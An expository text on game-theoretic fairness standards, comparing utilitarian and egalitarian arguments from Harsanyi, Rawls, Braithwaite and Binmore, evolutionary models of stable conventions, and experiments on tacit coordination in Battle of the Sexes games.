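One can calculate which equilibrium a standard recommends without having a reason to hold that standard. The best-known arguments for the utilitarian and egalitarian standards both rely on what people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy, but they differ on how a sensible person would choose without that knowledge.

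### An equal chance of either seat

The economist Harsanyi gave the utilitarian version of the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), which separates personal preferences from moral ones. A rich man who favours capitalism because it keeps him rich has a personal preference. It becomes a moral preference only if he would still hold it if he assumed he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place.

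In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, with (4,1) at B and (2,2) at S, such a person has an even chance of being the row player or the column player. B gives a payoff of 4 or 1, which averages 2.5, while S gives 2 for certain. Harsanyi assumes rational people maximise their expected utility, so this person would choose B. In any two-player game, the expected payoff is half the total, so the argument always favours the larger total.

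The chooser takes on the other person's tastes as well as their position. To judge what a meeting at B is worth to the column player, the row player has to imagine having the column player's biology and life history. Harsanyi thinks this comparison is meaningful because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, though he admits that people often get it wrong. The comparison gives a rate for converting one player's utility into the other's, which the players' own choices cannot provide, and that rate determines whether the argument favours B or S.

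A cautious person might still prefer a certain 2 to a gamble between 4 and 1, which can be reasonable if the payoffs are sums of money. Someone who values each doubling of the money equally would be indifferent, since 4 is double 2 and 1 is half of it, and anyone more cautious would prefer S. But if the payoffs are utilities of the kind Nash used, which come from people's choices between lotteries, they already account for caution, and refusing the gamble would contradict them.

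The philosopher John Rawls objected that such utilities measure people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how much people want things. In his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly. But the buyer may simply enjoy gambling, and we can't tell from the purchase alone which explanation is right.

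### Protecting the worse seat

Rawls (1999) puts the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. They do not know their social position, talents or even tastes, and have no basis for estimating the probability of being any particular person. Rawls argues that they then have reason to use the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. The worst payoff is 1 at B and 2 at S, so S ranks higher.

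Rawls does not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. He lists three features that make it plausible:

- The chooser cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls had in mind people choosing the principles of a whole society, who might otherwise risk serfdom. An evening out has none of these features to any great degree. There are only two positions a person could be in, so an even chance of each is a natural assumption. Nothing suggests that a person with 2 would care little about getting 4, and a payoff of 1 is disappointing but hardly intolerable. By his own conditions, then, the maximin rule supports S only weakly in this game.

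Harsanyi replies that maximin is irrational wherever it differs much from maximising expected utility. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi argues that following the rule amounts to treating the worst outcome as certain or nearly certain. The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes makes the point more exact. If you think you will be the column player with probability *q*, B is worth 4 − 3*q* to you, and you should prefer S only if *q* is above 2/3. If the row player's payoff at B were 1,000 instead of 4, *q* would have to be above 0.998.

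Harsanyi also attacks the moral principle that follows from the rule. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug would give them a few more months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the second patient, because they are worse off, while a utilitarian would give it to the first.

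Rawls had anticipated this kind of objection with a numerical example. One option gives 0 or *n*, and the other gives 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always picks the second, and he concedes that for a large enough *n* this is irrational. He answers that such choices do not arise when people design the basic institutions of a society, because equal liberties and fair opportunity limit the gaps. In a 1974 paper that Harsanyi quotes, he added that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which is not meant to guide how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called the defence "singularly inept", because a health service has to make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients at a time.

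Rawls's restriction means that his theory has little bearing on one couple's evening. A convention that determines who gives way in thousands of meetings between the same two groups is closer to what he had in mind.

Harsanyi's counterexamples apply to *absolute* priority for the worst-off, so one can accept all of them and still choose S. If we count the worse-off player's payoff three times, B scores 4 + 3 = 7 and S scores 2 + 6 = 8, which favors S. At *x* = 1,000, however, the same weights favor B by 1,003 to 8. Anyone who prefers B to S at *x* = 4 therefore has to defend equal weights, and objections to maximin are not enough to do that.

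Rawls has another argument for protecting the worse-off, which suits the game better because it does not rely on probabilities. The parties start from an equal division and accept an inequality only if it improves everyone's position, so those who gain least have a kind of veto. Starting from (2,2), the column player would veto a move to (4,1). Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that the equity criterion and the rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things" and that the case for the equity criterion does not depend on the rule.

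The veto argument depends instead on equality being the right starting point. A utilitarian can ask why the column player should be able to block a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 1. The argument also needs an equal outcome that the players can sustain. In the asymmetric Chicken game, the natural starting point is mutual swerving at (4,4). The column player would veto (8,1) and the row player would veto (2,5), which leaves mutual swerving, but neither player will stick to it in a single encounter.

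### The pianist and the trumpeter

*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) takes account of what the players could do to each other if they failed to agree, which neither argument so far does. In its example, two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other play. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they want to know how to divide the evenings fairly.

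Each would most like to play alone, and next best is for the other to play alone. They differ about the rest. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, whereas Matthew prefers the din to silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the payoffs in a form worked out by Luce and Raiffa, with each man's best evening set at 1 and his worst at 0:

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
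|---|---|---|
| **Luke silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

The equilibria are the two outcomes where one man plays and the other keeps quiet. Braithwaite recommends that out of every 43 evenings, Luke play on 17 and Matthew on 26.

For this he needed a common unit for the two men's payoffs. *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) describes the method. A player's prudential strategy is the one that guarantees him the most whatever the other does. Luke's is to play at random a quarter of the time, which guarantees him 3/8, and Matthew's is to play a fifth of the time, which guarantees him 1/5. A player's counter-prudential strategy is the one that most limits the other's payoff. Luke's is to play nine-tenths of the time, and Matthew's is to play five-eighths of the time.

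If Luke switches from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while Matthew stays prudential, Luke gains 221/600. If Matthew makes the same switch while Luke stays prudential, Matthew gains 221/720. Braithwaite assumed that these gains are equally valuable. That requires multiplying Luke's payoffs by 5 for every 6 by which we multiply Matthew's. Multiplying by 30 and 36 gives whole numbers:

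| | Luke | Matthew | Luke minus Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Matthew plays alone | 15 | 36 | −21 |
| Both play | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Neither plays | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The next step comes from an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. If Luke tries to maximize the difference in the last column and Matthew tries to minimize it, Luke does better by playing, both when Matthew plays (−4 rather than −21) and when he doesn't (22 rather than 5). Matthew also does better by playing in either case, so both play and the difference is −4. The arbitrator keeps that difference but moves the men to the best outcome that has it. If Luke plays alone on a fraction *λ* of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, the average difference is 22*λ* − 21(1 − *λ*), which equals −4 when *λ* = 17/43. Each man is then about 20.9 better off than if they both played every night.

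Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke because, according to Rawls, both would play if they failed to agree, and Matthew minds that less. In Rawls's variant of the example, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist. Matthew then has nothing to gain from an agreement, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, and he credits the philosopher J. R. Lucas with a similar objection in 1959. In his view, the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point, and he designed the veil of ignorance to provide one.

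His claim holds for the original numbers. If the arbitrator starts from silence instead of noise, the difference to preserve is 5 instead of −4, and the same equation gives *λ* = 26/43. Luke now gets 26 evenings and Matthew 17, although neither man's tastes have changed.

Other rules divide the evenings very differently:

| Rule | Luke's share of the evenings |
|---|---|
| Largest total, in Braithwaite's unit | 0 |
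| Nash product, starting from both playing | 1/14, about 7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, starting from both playing | 4/11, about 36% |
| Braithwaite | 17/43, about 40% |
| Equal payoffs, in Braithwaite's unit | 21/43, about 49% |
| Braithwaite's method, starting from silence | 26/43, about 60% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* print the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which do not sum to 1. The denominators should be 11. The notes also give Luke 7/23 for equal gains, because they use the units of the first matrix instead of Braithwaite's.

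Ignoring threats does not necessarily help Luke. A utilitarian who accepts Braithwaite's unit would have Matthew play every night, for a total of 51 against 38. The equal division, 21 evenings to 22, also assumes that the two men's worst evenings are equally bad. Suppes found that Braithwaite's defence of the unit rested almost entirely on intricate geometry, and doubted that two quarrelling neighbours would accept an arbitrator's advice on those grounds.

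### Fairness without an enforcer

Rawls and Harsanyi use the veil of ignorance to work out what is right. The economist Binmore (2007) thinks it also describes how fairness works in practice. On his view, people share a sense of fairness because groups constantly face games with several equilibria, and a group that can quickly agree on one avoids a damaging fight over which to play. He proposes that all the fairness norms people actually use share a structure, and that Rawls's thought experiment captures it in simplified form.

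Binmore distinguishes a "game of life" from a "game of morals". The game of life is everything people can do to one another, repeated indefinitely, and no outside party can make them keep a promise. In the game of morals, either player can ask to go behind the veil of ignorance and reconsider which equilibrium of the game of life they should play. The result is only a proposal, so it must be an equilibrium of the game of life to last.

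Harsanyi's method leads to the utilitarian answer if someone enforces the agreement made behind the veil, and to the egalitarian answer if nobody does. Suppose two players behind the veil choose (4,1) because it gives each of them 2.5 on average. When the veil lifts, one of them is the column player, with a payoff of 1. An outside authority could hold that player to the agreement. Without one, the column player can ask to go back behind the veil, where the average payoff is again 2.5. The loser always has a reason to ask for another draw, so the agreement is never final. At (2,2), both players get the same payoff, so neither has lost the draw.

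The step most open to challenge is the assumption that the column player has a right to ask again. The outcome (4,1) is a Nash equilibrium, so it needs no enforcement, even if it is unfair. The column player can unsettle it only by reopening the question and getting the row player to listen. That is plausible for neighbours who meet every week, but much less so for strangers or for people whose complaints the other side can ignore.

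Equality also has to be measured in some unit, and Binmore expects social evolution to give people a shared standard for comparing their gains. If that standard multiplied the column player's payoffs by three, the players would reach equality by meeting at B on four evenings out of five. Binmore's egalitarianism therefore does not guarantee the weaker party a good deal, because history may have biased the standard.

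Seabright (2006) thinks it plausible that people systematically care about others to some degree, and argues that Binmore's theory would be more useful if it included this. A row player who cares about the column player may prefer (2,2) even with no prospect of being asked to renegotiate.

### Before and after the toss

The equal chance in Harsanyi's argument is imaginary, but players can make it real by tossing a fair coin to decide who gets the row player's role in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes.

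One can judge this arrangement by people's prospects before the toss (the *ex ante* view) or by what they have afterwards (the *ex post* view). A utilitarian chooses B on either view. An egalitarian who looks at prospects also chooses B, because each player's expected payoff is 2.5 under B and 2 under S. An egalitarian who looks at results would have chosen S, because B leaves one player with 4 and the other with 1.

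Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that never choose an outcome if another would be better for everyone. He showed that such a rule must be utilitarian if it gives the same result on average whether people apply it before or after the uncertainty is resolved. A weaker condition lets timing matter, provided that nobody loses by settling the question early. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition together with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's solution satisfies independence and never chooses an outcome if another would be better for everyone, so someone can lose under it by settling early. In the example, settling early under the egalitarian rule gives each player an extra 0.5.

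The coin also leads to a short argument for choosing (4,1) over (2,2) even when nobody tosses for seats:

1. A fair toss between two results is as good as the average of their scores.
2. (4,1) and (1,4) score the same, because the judge is impartial. By step 1, a toss between them has that score too.
3. Both players prefer the toss, which gives them 2.5 each, to a certain (2,2). If the judge respects unanimous preferences, the toss scores higher than (2,2).
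4. Therefore (4,1) also scores higher than (2,2).

Harsanyi's 1955 paper includes a general theorem with similar premises. An egalitarian who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of those premises. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the first. Suppose that two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have. If only final results matter, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them. Diamond thought the toss was plainly better, because it gives the other person a fair chance. Someone who agrees can rank the toss first, (2,2) second and (4,1) without a toss last.

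That ranking takes some discipline to maintain after the coin has landed. The players can still go to S, and a judge who considers only the options still available would tell them to, which would defeat the purpose of tossing. To stand by the result, the judge has to take into account that the loser had a chance. A utilitarian can instead answer Diamond by saying that if people value having had a chance, that value belongs in their payoffs.

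An egalitarian who cares only about results can instead reject the third step and prefer (2,2) to the toss. The drawback is that this denies two people a gamble they both want. Overruling them seems right in some cases, such as when they agree only because they have different beliefs about the odds. Harsanyi's theorems fit poorly with settings where people form their own probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) regard this as a serious challenge to using the theorems. But there is little room to disagree about the odds of a fair coin tossed in plain view.

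In the original game, no coin toss assigns the roles. The column player who gets 1 at B never had a chance of getting 4, so Diamond's reason for accepting an unequal result does not apply. It would apply if the players regularly swapped roles, as drivers do when they are sometimes on the main road and sometimes on the side road. Always giving way to the main road would be like playing (4,1) with the roles redrawn each day, and over time everyone could expect an average payoff close to 2.5.

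## Evolutionary models of which convention lasts

A rule such as giving way to the main road can take hold without anyone arguing for it. Evolutionary game theorists study how such conventions arise, and which ones last, in large populations whose members meet at random. Binmore's account of fairness needs people who can ask to renegotiate, whereas the people in these models only observe what others have been doing and respond to it. Even so, one version leads to the egalitarian outcome.

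### How a population changes its convention

In a simple evolutionary model, 100 row players and 100 column players repeatedly meet in random pairs and play the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of (4,1) at B and (2,2) at S. Each person usually chooses the best reply to what the other group did in the last round. If everyone goes to B, B is everyone's best reply in the next round, so the convention continues. Occasionally someone goes to S by mistake or as an experiment. A single deviation doesn't change anyone's best reply, but if more than a third of the row players go to S in the same round, S becomes the column players' best reply. Once the column players switch, S becomes the row players' best reply too, and the whole population ends up at S.

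Conventions in such a model can last for a long time and then collapse quickly. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) gives the example of foot binding, which was a norm in China for many centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

Given enough time, deviations will overturn any convention, but some survive far longer than others. If each person deviates with a small probability *ε*, a change that needs *k* people to deviate at once has a probability of roughly *ε*ᵏ. With *ε* at 1%, a convention that takes one more deviation to overturn is about a hundred times less likely to fall in any round. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, the population spends almost all its time at one convention, or at a few if there is a tie, and these conventions are called stochastically stable. When there are only two conventions, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more deviations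 to overturn.

In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, a third of the row players can end the convention at B, and a third of the column players can end the convention at S. The two conventions are equally hard to leave, so both are stochastically stable. If the row player's payoff at B rises above 4, fewer column players can draw the row players back to B, and only B is stochastically stable. B also becomes risk-dominant at this threshold. Young (1996) notes in *Social Coordination and Social Change* that the stochastically stable convention in a two-option coordination game is always the risk-dominant one.

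### Contract games

A contract game is a Battle of the Sexes with many possible agreements. Each side names an agreement. If they name the same one, they get its payoffs, and otherwise they get nothing. Landlords and tenants are in roughly this position when they propose how to share a crop.

Young's 1996 paper gives an example in which a married couple's property belongs entirely to the man, entirely to the woman, or to both jointly. Sole ownership pays the owner 5 and the spouse 1, joint ownership pays 3 each, and incompatible claims pay nothing. Suppose the norm is that men own everything. If one man in six proposes that his wife own everything instead, women do as well by claiming it all (1/6 × 5) as by conceding it all (5/6 × 1), and any larger share would give them reason to abandon the norm. Joint ownership is the norm that lasts because three-eighths of one group would have to depart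 from it before the other group had reason to switch.

Joint ownership would last even if it were somewhat wasteful. Young notes that any payoff above √5, or about 2.24, is enough. At 2.5 each, the couple's total would be 5, compared with 6 under sole ownership, so the stochastically stable norm would not be the utilitarian one.

In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) considered many possible agreements, closely spaced along a curve where one side can gain only if the other loses. The agreement that lasts is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff. As in the marriage example, the most disruptive thing one group can do is offer the other its best possible deal. People are most easily tempted to switch when their current payoff is a small fraction of what they could get, so the hardest convention to leave is the one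 where both sides get the same fraction.

### Who deviates, and how often

In the marriage example, the men end male ownership by accidentally offering to give up their property, which is an odd account of reform. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, assumed instead that people who depart from the best reply do so intentionally and only ask for more. Under this assumption, the groups that gain from a change are the ones that bring it about.

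Their example has three agreements, which pay the row and column players (5,60), (12,20) and (36,1). If people deviate in any direction, row players will abandon (5,60) once 12% of the column players offer them (36,1). Ending (12,20) takes 25% of one group, so (12,20) is the convention that lasts. If people deviate only to ask for more, nobody makes such generous offers. It then takes 75% of the row players to move the column players from (5,60) to (12,20), and 71% of the column players to move the row players back. The convention that lasts is now (5,60), which has the largest product of payoffs. With many finely spaced agreements and groups of equal size, intentional deviations lead to the Nash solution. In this example they leave the poorer side with 5 instead of 12, so asking for more doesn't by itself protect the poor.

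Both models treat deviations as uniform: every deviation that can occur is equally likely, whatever it costs the person who makes it. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, replaced this assumption with the logit rule, under which costly deviations are rarer. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option *i* is

exp(*π*ᵢ/*η*) / Σⱼ exp(*π*ⱼ/*η*),

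where *π*ᵢ is the payoff the person expects from option *i* and *η* is the amount of noise in their choices. As *η* approaches zero, the person almost always chooses the best reply. Take *η* = 0.25 in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes. A column player at the B convention gives up a payoff of 1 by going to S and does so about 1.8% of the time. A row player at the S convention gives up 2 by going to B and does so only about 0.03% of the time.

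Combining the two distinctions gives four processes, each with a different long-run result. To compare them, suppose that if an agreement gives the row player *t*, the column player gets 5 − *t*²/20. The row player can then get at most 10 and the column player at most 5.

| How people deviate | Solution that lasts | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in any direction | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.18, 3.09 | 9.27 |
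| Uniform, only asking for more | Nash | 5.77, 3.33 | 9.11 |
| Logit, in any direction | "Logit" solution | 5.00, 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Logit, only asking for more | Egalitarian | 4.14, 4.14 | 8.28 |

Under the Logit solution, which was new, raising one side's best possible payoff can leave that side worse off. Suppose the possible agreements form a straight line and each side can get at most 10, so both get 5. If the row player's maximum rises to 11, the row player's payoff falls to about 4.71. With a higher maximum, it takes fewer generous offers to tempt row players away from conventions that already treat them well, so those conventions become less stable. Hwang and colleagues call the solution a "cautionary tale" because it comes from one of the most common choice rules in social science, yet nobody would have proposed it as a standard of fairness.

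### Why the last process protects the poorest

When people only ask for more and the possible agreements are finely spaced, the easiest way to leave a convention is for one group to demand the next agreement in its favor. That agreement is only slightly worse for the other group, which will accept it once about half of the first group insists on it. This share is about the same whichever group makes the demand.

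The remaining factor is how willing people are to deviate. Someone who demands a new agreement while everyone else follows the old one gets nothing that round and so loses their current payoff. People with the lowest payoffs lose least and therefore deviate most. In the table, a column player who holds out for more gives up 3.33 at the Nash solution, while a player on either side gives up at least 4.14 at the egalitarian solution. No other agreement has so high a minimum, so the egalitarian convention lasts because its worst-off members are the least likely to leave it.

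No player in this model cares about equality or knows what the other side earns. Their payoffs still have to be comparable, because the logit rule assumes that losing one unit deters row and column players equally. Tripling the column players' payoffs without adjusting the noise would make column players deviate less often and move the lasting convention in the row players' favour. The uniform processes do not depend on the units in this way. "Egalitarian" therefore means equal in units that measure how strongly losses deter people, which may differ from how much the losses hurt them.

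The same calculation works for games with just two conventions. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, where *x* is the row player's payoff at B, the first three processes in the table all favour B when *x* is above 4. The last one always favours S. At *x* = 4, ending the B convention would take two-thirds of the column players refusing to follow it, each losing 1, while ending the S convention would take two-thirds of the row players refusing to follow it, each losing 2. The loss to each column player who refuses to follow B stays at 1 however large *x* becomes.

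The asymmetric Chicken game behaves the same way if separate groups fill the two roles. The first three processes favour the row player's equilibrium when the payoff *t* for going straight alone is above 6, as risk dominance does. The last always favours (2,5), the more egalitarian of the two equilibria. Mutual swerving cannot become a convention under any of these processes, because it is not an equilibrium.

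With only two conventions, however, the one that lasts may not match the egalitarian standard, since the share of people who must deviate can be well above a half. Suppose the equilibria of a Battle of the Sexes pay (12,10) and (9,30). An egalitarian chooses (12,10). Ending that convention requires 57% of the column players to deviate, losing 10 each, while ending the other requires 75% of the row players to deviate, losing 9 each. The (9,30) convention lasts because it is harder to end.

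### How people deviate in the laboratory

Which process matters in practice depends on how people deviate, and Hwang and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Hong Kong. Each of five sessions had two groups of ten, who played a contract game with five options for 200 rounds in random pairs. In each round, participants had a 90% chance of being allowed to change their choice in three sessions and a 50% chance in the other two. They saw their own payoffs and what the other group had chosen in the previous round, but not the other group's payoffs, so they could not apply a norm of fairness from outside the laboratory.

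More than 90% of choices were best replies, and every session settled on a convention. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83%) could be read as intentional because the person asked for more than the best reply offered. But about 62% would have counted as intentional even if people had deviated at random, because most deviations came from people whose best reply was one of their less profitable options, so most of their alternatives paid more. The difference of about 21 percentage points is still substantial.

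There is more direct evidence that people deviate less when they have more to lose. When the best reply was an option that ranked second for one group and fourth for the other, the better-off group deviated in 2% of its opportunities and the worse-off group in 11%. A regression for each session also showed this pattern. Both findings fit the logit process with intentional deviations, so Hwang and colleagues infer that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to last.

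The experiment could not show this happening. Three sessions settled on the Nash solution, one on the option that was both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the Logit solution, and one on the egalitarian solution. These results depend on where each group happened to start, whereas the theory concerns what happens after many changes of convention. Such changes are rare even in small groups. If ten people each deviated independently in 11% of rounds, seven would deviate in the same round about once in 60,000 rounds. People also deviated less as the sessions went on, so the wait could be even longer.

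In three pilot sessions, participants could see the other group's payoffs, and all three sessions converged on the egalitarian solution within a few rounds. That is too quick for the evolutionary process to explain. The participants probably already held a norm of equality, though three sessions are very little evidence.

Changes might come faster outside the laboratory because people often deviate together, in response to a speech or a news story. Young argues that this does not change the relative stability of conventions if each event affects only a small part of the population and is equally likely to affect either group. The second condition is doubtful where one group is better organised than the other.

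### Group size and the cost of a mismatch

The egalitarian result assumes that the two groups are the same size. Naidu and colleagues found that smaller groups have an advantage when deviations are intentional, because a large share of a small group is more likely to deviate by chance. Suppose the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes has only 10 row players and 100 column players. Ending S takes 7 row players who give up 2 each, or 14 in total. Ending B takes 67 column players who give up 1 each, or 67 in total. B therefore lasts, even under the process that favoured S when the groups were the same size. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) use this effect to explain how a small elite can benefit for long periods from a convention that is unequal and inefficient.

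The result also depends on what happens when demands don't match. In a Nash demand game, such as Schelling's division of $100, both players get what they claim as long as the claims fit within the total. A player who asks for too little therefore loses much less than in a contract game, where any mismatch leaves both players with nothing. This makes it easier for a convention to change through one side lowering its demands. Three of the four processes then lead to the Nash solution. The exception is again the logit process with intentional deviations, for which Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, derive a new solution that is more equal than Nash's. This process still favours equality in the demand game, but it no longer leads to full equality. Battle of the Sexes is a contract game, so the full-equality result is the relevant one there.

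A convention may also treat a group badly because its members are poorly informed, whatever the payoffs are. In an experiment by the economist Gallo, which Young describes in his 2015 review, six buyers repeatedly bargained over 17 units with a computerised seller and learned about the seller's earlier demands from their contacts in a network. The buyers demanded about 10% more when everyone had four contacts than when five of the six had only one. The model predicts this, because a few tough demands can change the expectations of someone who has seen little else.

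### Models that select the largest total

None of the four processes selects for the largest total payoff. In the example with the curved frontier, the utilitarian choice is (10,0), which is not a convention because the column players get nothing and have no reason to keep to it. When a process favours the utilitarian outcome, as three of them do in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes with *x* above 4, it is because that outcome also has the larger product of payoffs.

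Some learning rules, however, select the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed one for players who see only their own payoffs. A content player repeats the same action but experiments with a small probability *ε*. If the player's payoff falls below its usual level for two rounds in a row because of what others did, the player becomes discontent and tries actions at random. The higher the current action's payoff, the more likely the player is to accept it and stop searching. For example, a commuter might try other routes after several slow journeys on the usual one.

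The total payoff matters because it affects how easily discontent players settle into an equilibrium. Leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments, whatever its payoffs, so all equilibria are about equally hard to leave. A player accepts a payoff of *u* with probability *ε* raised to a power that falls linearly as *u* rises, for example 0.2 − 0.02*u*. When both players have to accept, their probabilities multiply and the powers add up, so the chance that both accept depends only on the sum of their payoffs. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the combined power is 0.30 at B and 0.32 at S, so the players settle at B far more often as *ε* becomes very small.

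Pradelski and Young intend the rule for engineered systems, whose designers can build it into each component. They do not claim that people learn this way. Like the utilitarian standard, the rule relies on payoffs in comparable units.

*Decentralized trade, random utility and the evolution of social welfare* (Kandori, Serrano and Volij, 2008) found that logit noise in models of trade favours allocations that maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Because logit choice can lead towards equality in a contract game but towards a maximum weighted sum in a market, the noise alone does not determine which standard prevails.

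Young, Marden and Pao, in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, prove that players who follow a related rule spend most of their time at the combination of actions with the largest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the asymmetric Chicken game with *t* = 6.5, these players would usually both swerve, for a total of 8. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, the row player would usually go straight and the column player would swerve, for a total of 7.5.

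## Experiments in which people choose once

In the evolutionary models, people watch many rounds of play and adjust, but two strangers who meet once and cannot talk can rely only on the payoffs and anything else about the game that they both notice. The clearest evidence about such single encounters comes from experiments in which students choose for money without seeing what their partners chose. Three of the experiments below showed participants the results of earlier rounds, so they are weaker evidence.

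### Three predictions for one game

In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs are (4,1) at equilibrium B and (2,2) at equilibrium S. The outcome for two strangers depends on what they care about and how they predict each other's choices. Three accounts of these motives and predictions lead to different outcomes.

Some people dislike unequal payoffs enough to give up money to avoid them, which economists call inequity aversion. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, a player's utility is their own payoff, minus *α* times any amount by which the other player is ahead, minus *β* times any amount by which the other is behind. The column player then values B at 1 − 3*α*. If *α* is above 1/3, this is worse than the 0 from missing each other, so the column player goes to S whatever the row player does. A row player who expects this goes to S too, even one who doesn't mind being ahead.

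Other people care about the total payoff. Suppose each player adds a fraction *w* of the other's payoff to their own. The column player then values B at 1 + 4*w* and S at 2 + 2*w*, so prefers B if *w* is above 1/2. The row player prefers B anyway, so both choose B.

Level-k reasoning is an account of how people predict each other's choices. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In this game, a level-1 row player goes to B, where the average payoff is 2 rather than 1, and a level-1 column player goes to S. Level-2 players each go to the other's favourite. Two players at the same level above 0 therefore always miss each other, while a level-1 player and a level-2 player always meet. The model in Alaoui, Janezic and Penta's *Coordination and Sophistication* similarly implies that,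 in some standard games, coordination is more likely when the players think their cognitive abilities differ.

### Small conflicts and salient labels

Schelling thought that people solve such problems by finding a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both of them, possibly for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well this works when the players prefer different outcomes. In one of their games, each player picks one of two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower or the less prominent AT&T Building, and they earn money only if they pick the same one. In the instructions, Crawford and colleagues asked participants to imagine a match with a University of Chicago student.

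When the payoffs were equal, salient labels helped people coordinate. When each player earned slightly more at a different outcome, the labels lost much of their effect. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) note in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* that in the most extreme cases, a 2% difference was enough to push coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

People coordinate less often than they would by tossing coins if most of them insist on their own favourite, or if most give way. Suppose each player chooses their own favourite with probability *p*. They meet only if one insists and the other gives way, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1/2 when *p* is 1/2 and lower otherwise. A label helps only if it makes the two players behave differently, so that the player who prefers the Sears Tower insists and the other gives way.

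Crawford and colleagues explain their results with a version of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players follow the payoffs and use labels only to break ties. In this model, players use labels when the payoffs are equal and ignore them as soon as there is any conflict. The model explains the sudden drop but overstates it, because labels still help a little when interests conflict.

### Conflict or inequality?

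An ordinary Battle of the Sexes differs from a coordination game with equal payoffs in two ways. The players disagree about where to meet, and one of them gets more wherever they meet. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, devised a game that has only the second difference. A couple have agreed to have pizza but not where, and they cannot contact each other. Each likes the town's two pizzerias equally, but the wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does. The payoffs are therefore unequal at both pizzerias, but the couple don't disagree about which to choose.

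Two hundred students at the University of East Anglia played this game and related ones as a bargaining task. Each player saw two discs on a grid, along with what each disc was worth to each player, and claimed the discs they wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. The two values were £10 and £11 in the least unequal version and £4 and £17 in the most unequal one. In some games each player had one disc closer to them, which made "take the closer one" an obvious focal point. The rates below come from pairing each participant's choices with those of everyone they could have faced.

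| Game | Conflict of interest | Unequal payoffs | Coordination with the closeness cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | no | no | 80% | 46% |
| Pizza Night | no | yes | 73% | 44% |
| Battle of the Sexes | yes | yes | 51% | 38% |

With the cue, inequality lowered coordination by 7 percentage points, an effect only just distinguishable from zero, and conflict lowered it by a further 22. Even when one player got £17 and the other £4, 93% of the disadvantaged players who claimed a single disc took the close one.

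Results from a related game are even harder to reconcile with strong inequity aversion. Both players could get £4, or one could get £17 and the other £4. The player who gets £4 either way should prefer the equal outcome if inequity-averse. Yet 94% of these players' single-disc claims were for the disc that led to the unequal outcome. They may have wanted the other player to have the money, or expected that player to go for £17.

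Without the cue, people playing Battle of the Sexes yielded too often to coordinate well in one game and too rarely in another. When the values were £10 and £11, only 21% of those claiming one disc went for the £11, so two such players would coordinate about 33% of the time. When the values were £4 and £17, 73% went for the larger sum, and two such players would coordinate about 39% of the time. In the randomised equilibrium, the shares going for the larger sum would be 52% and 81%, which is far from the result in the first game but roughly right for the second.

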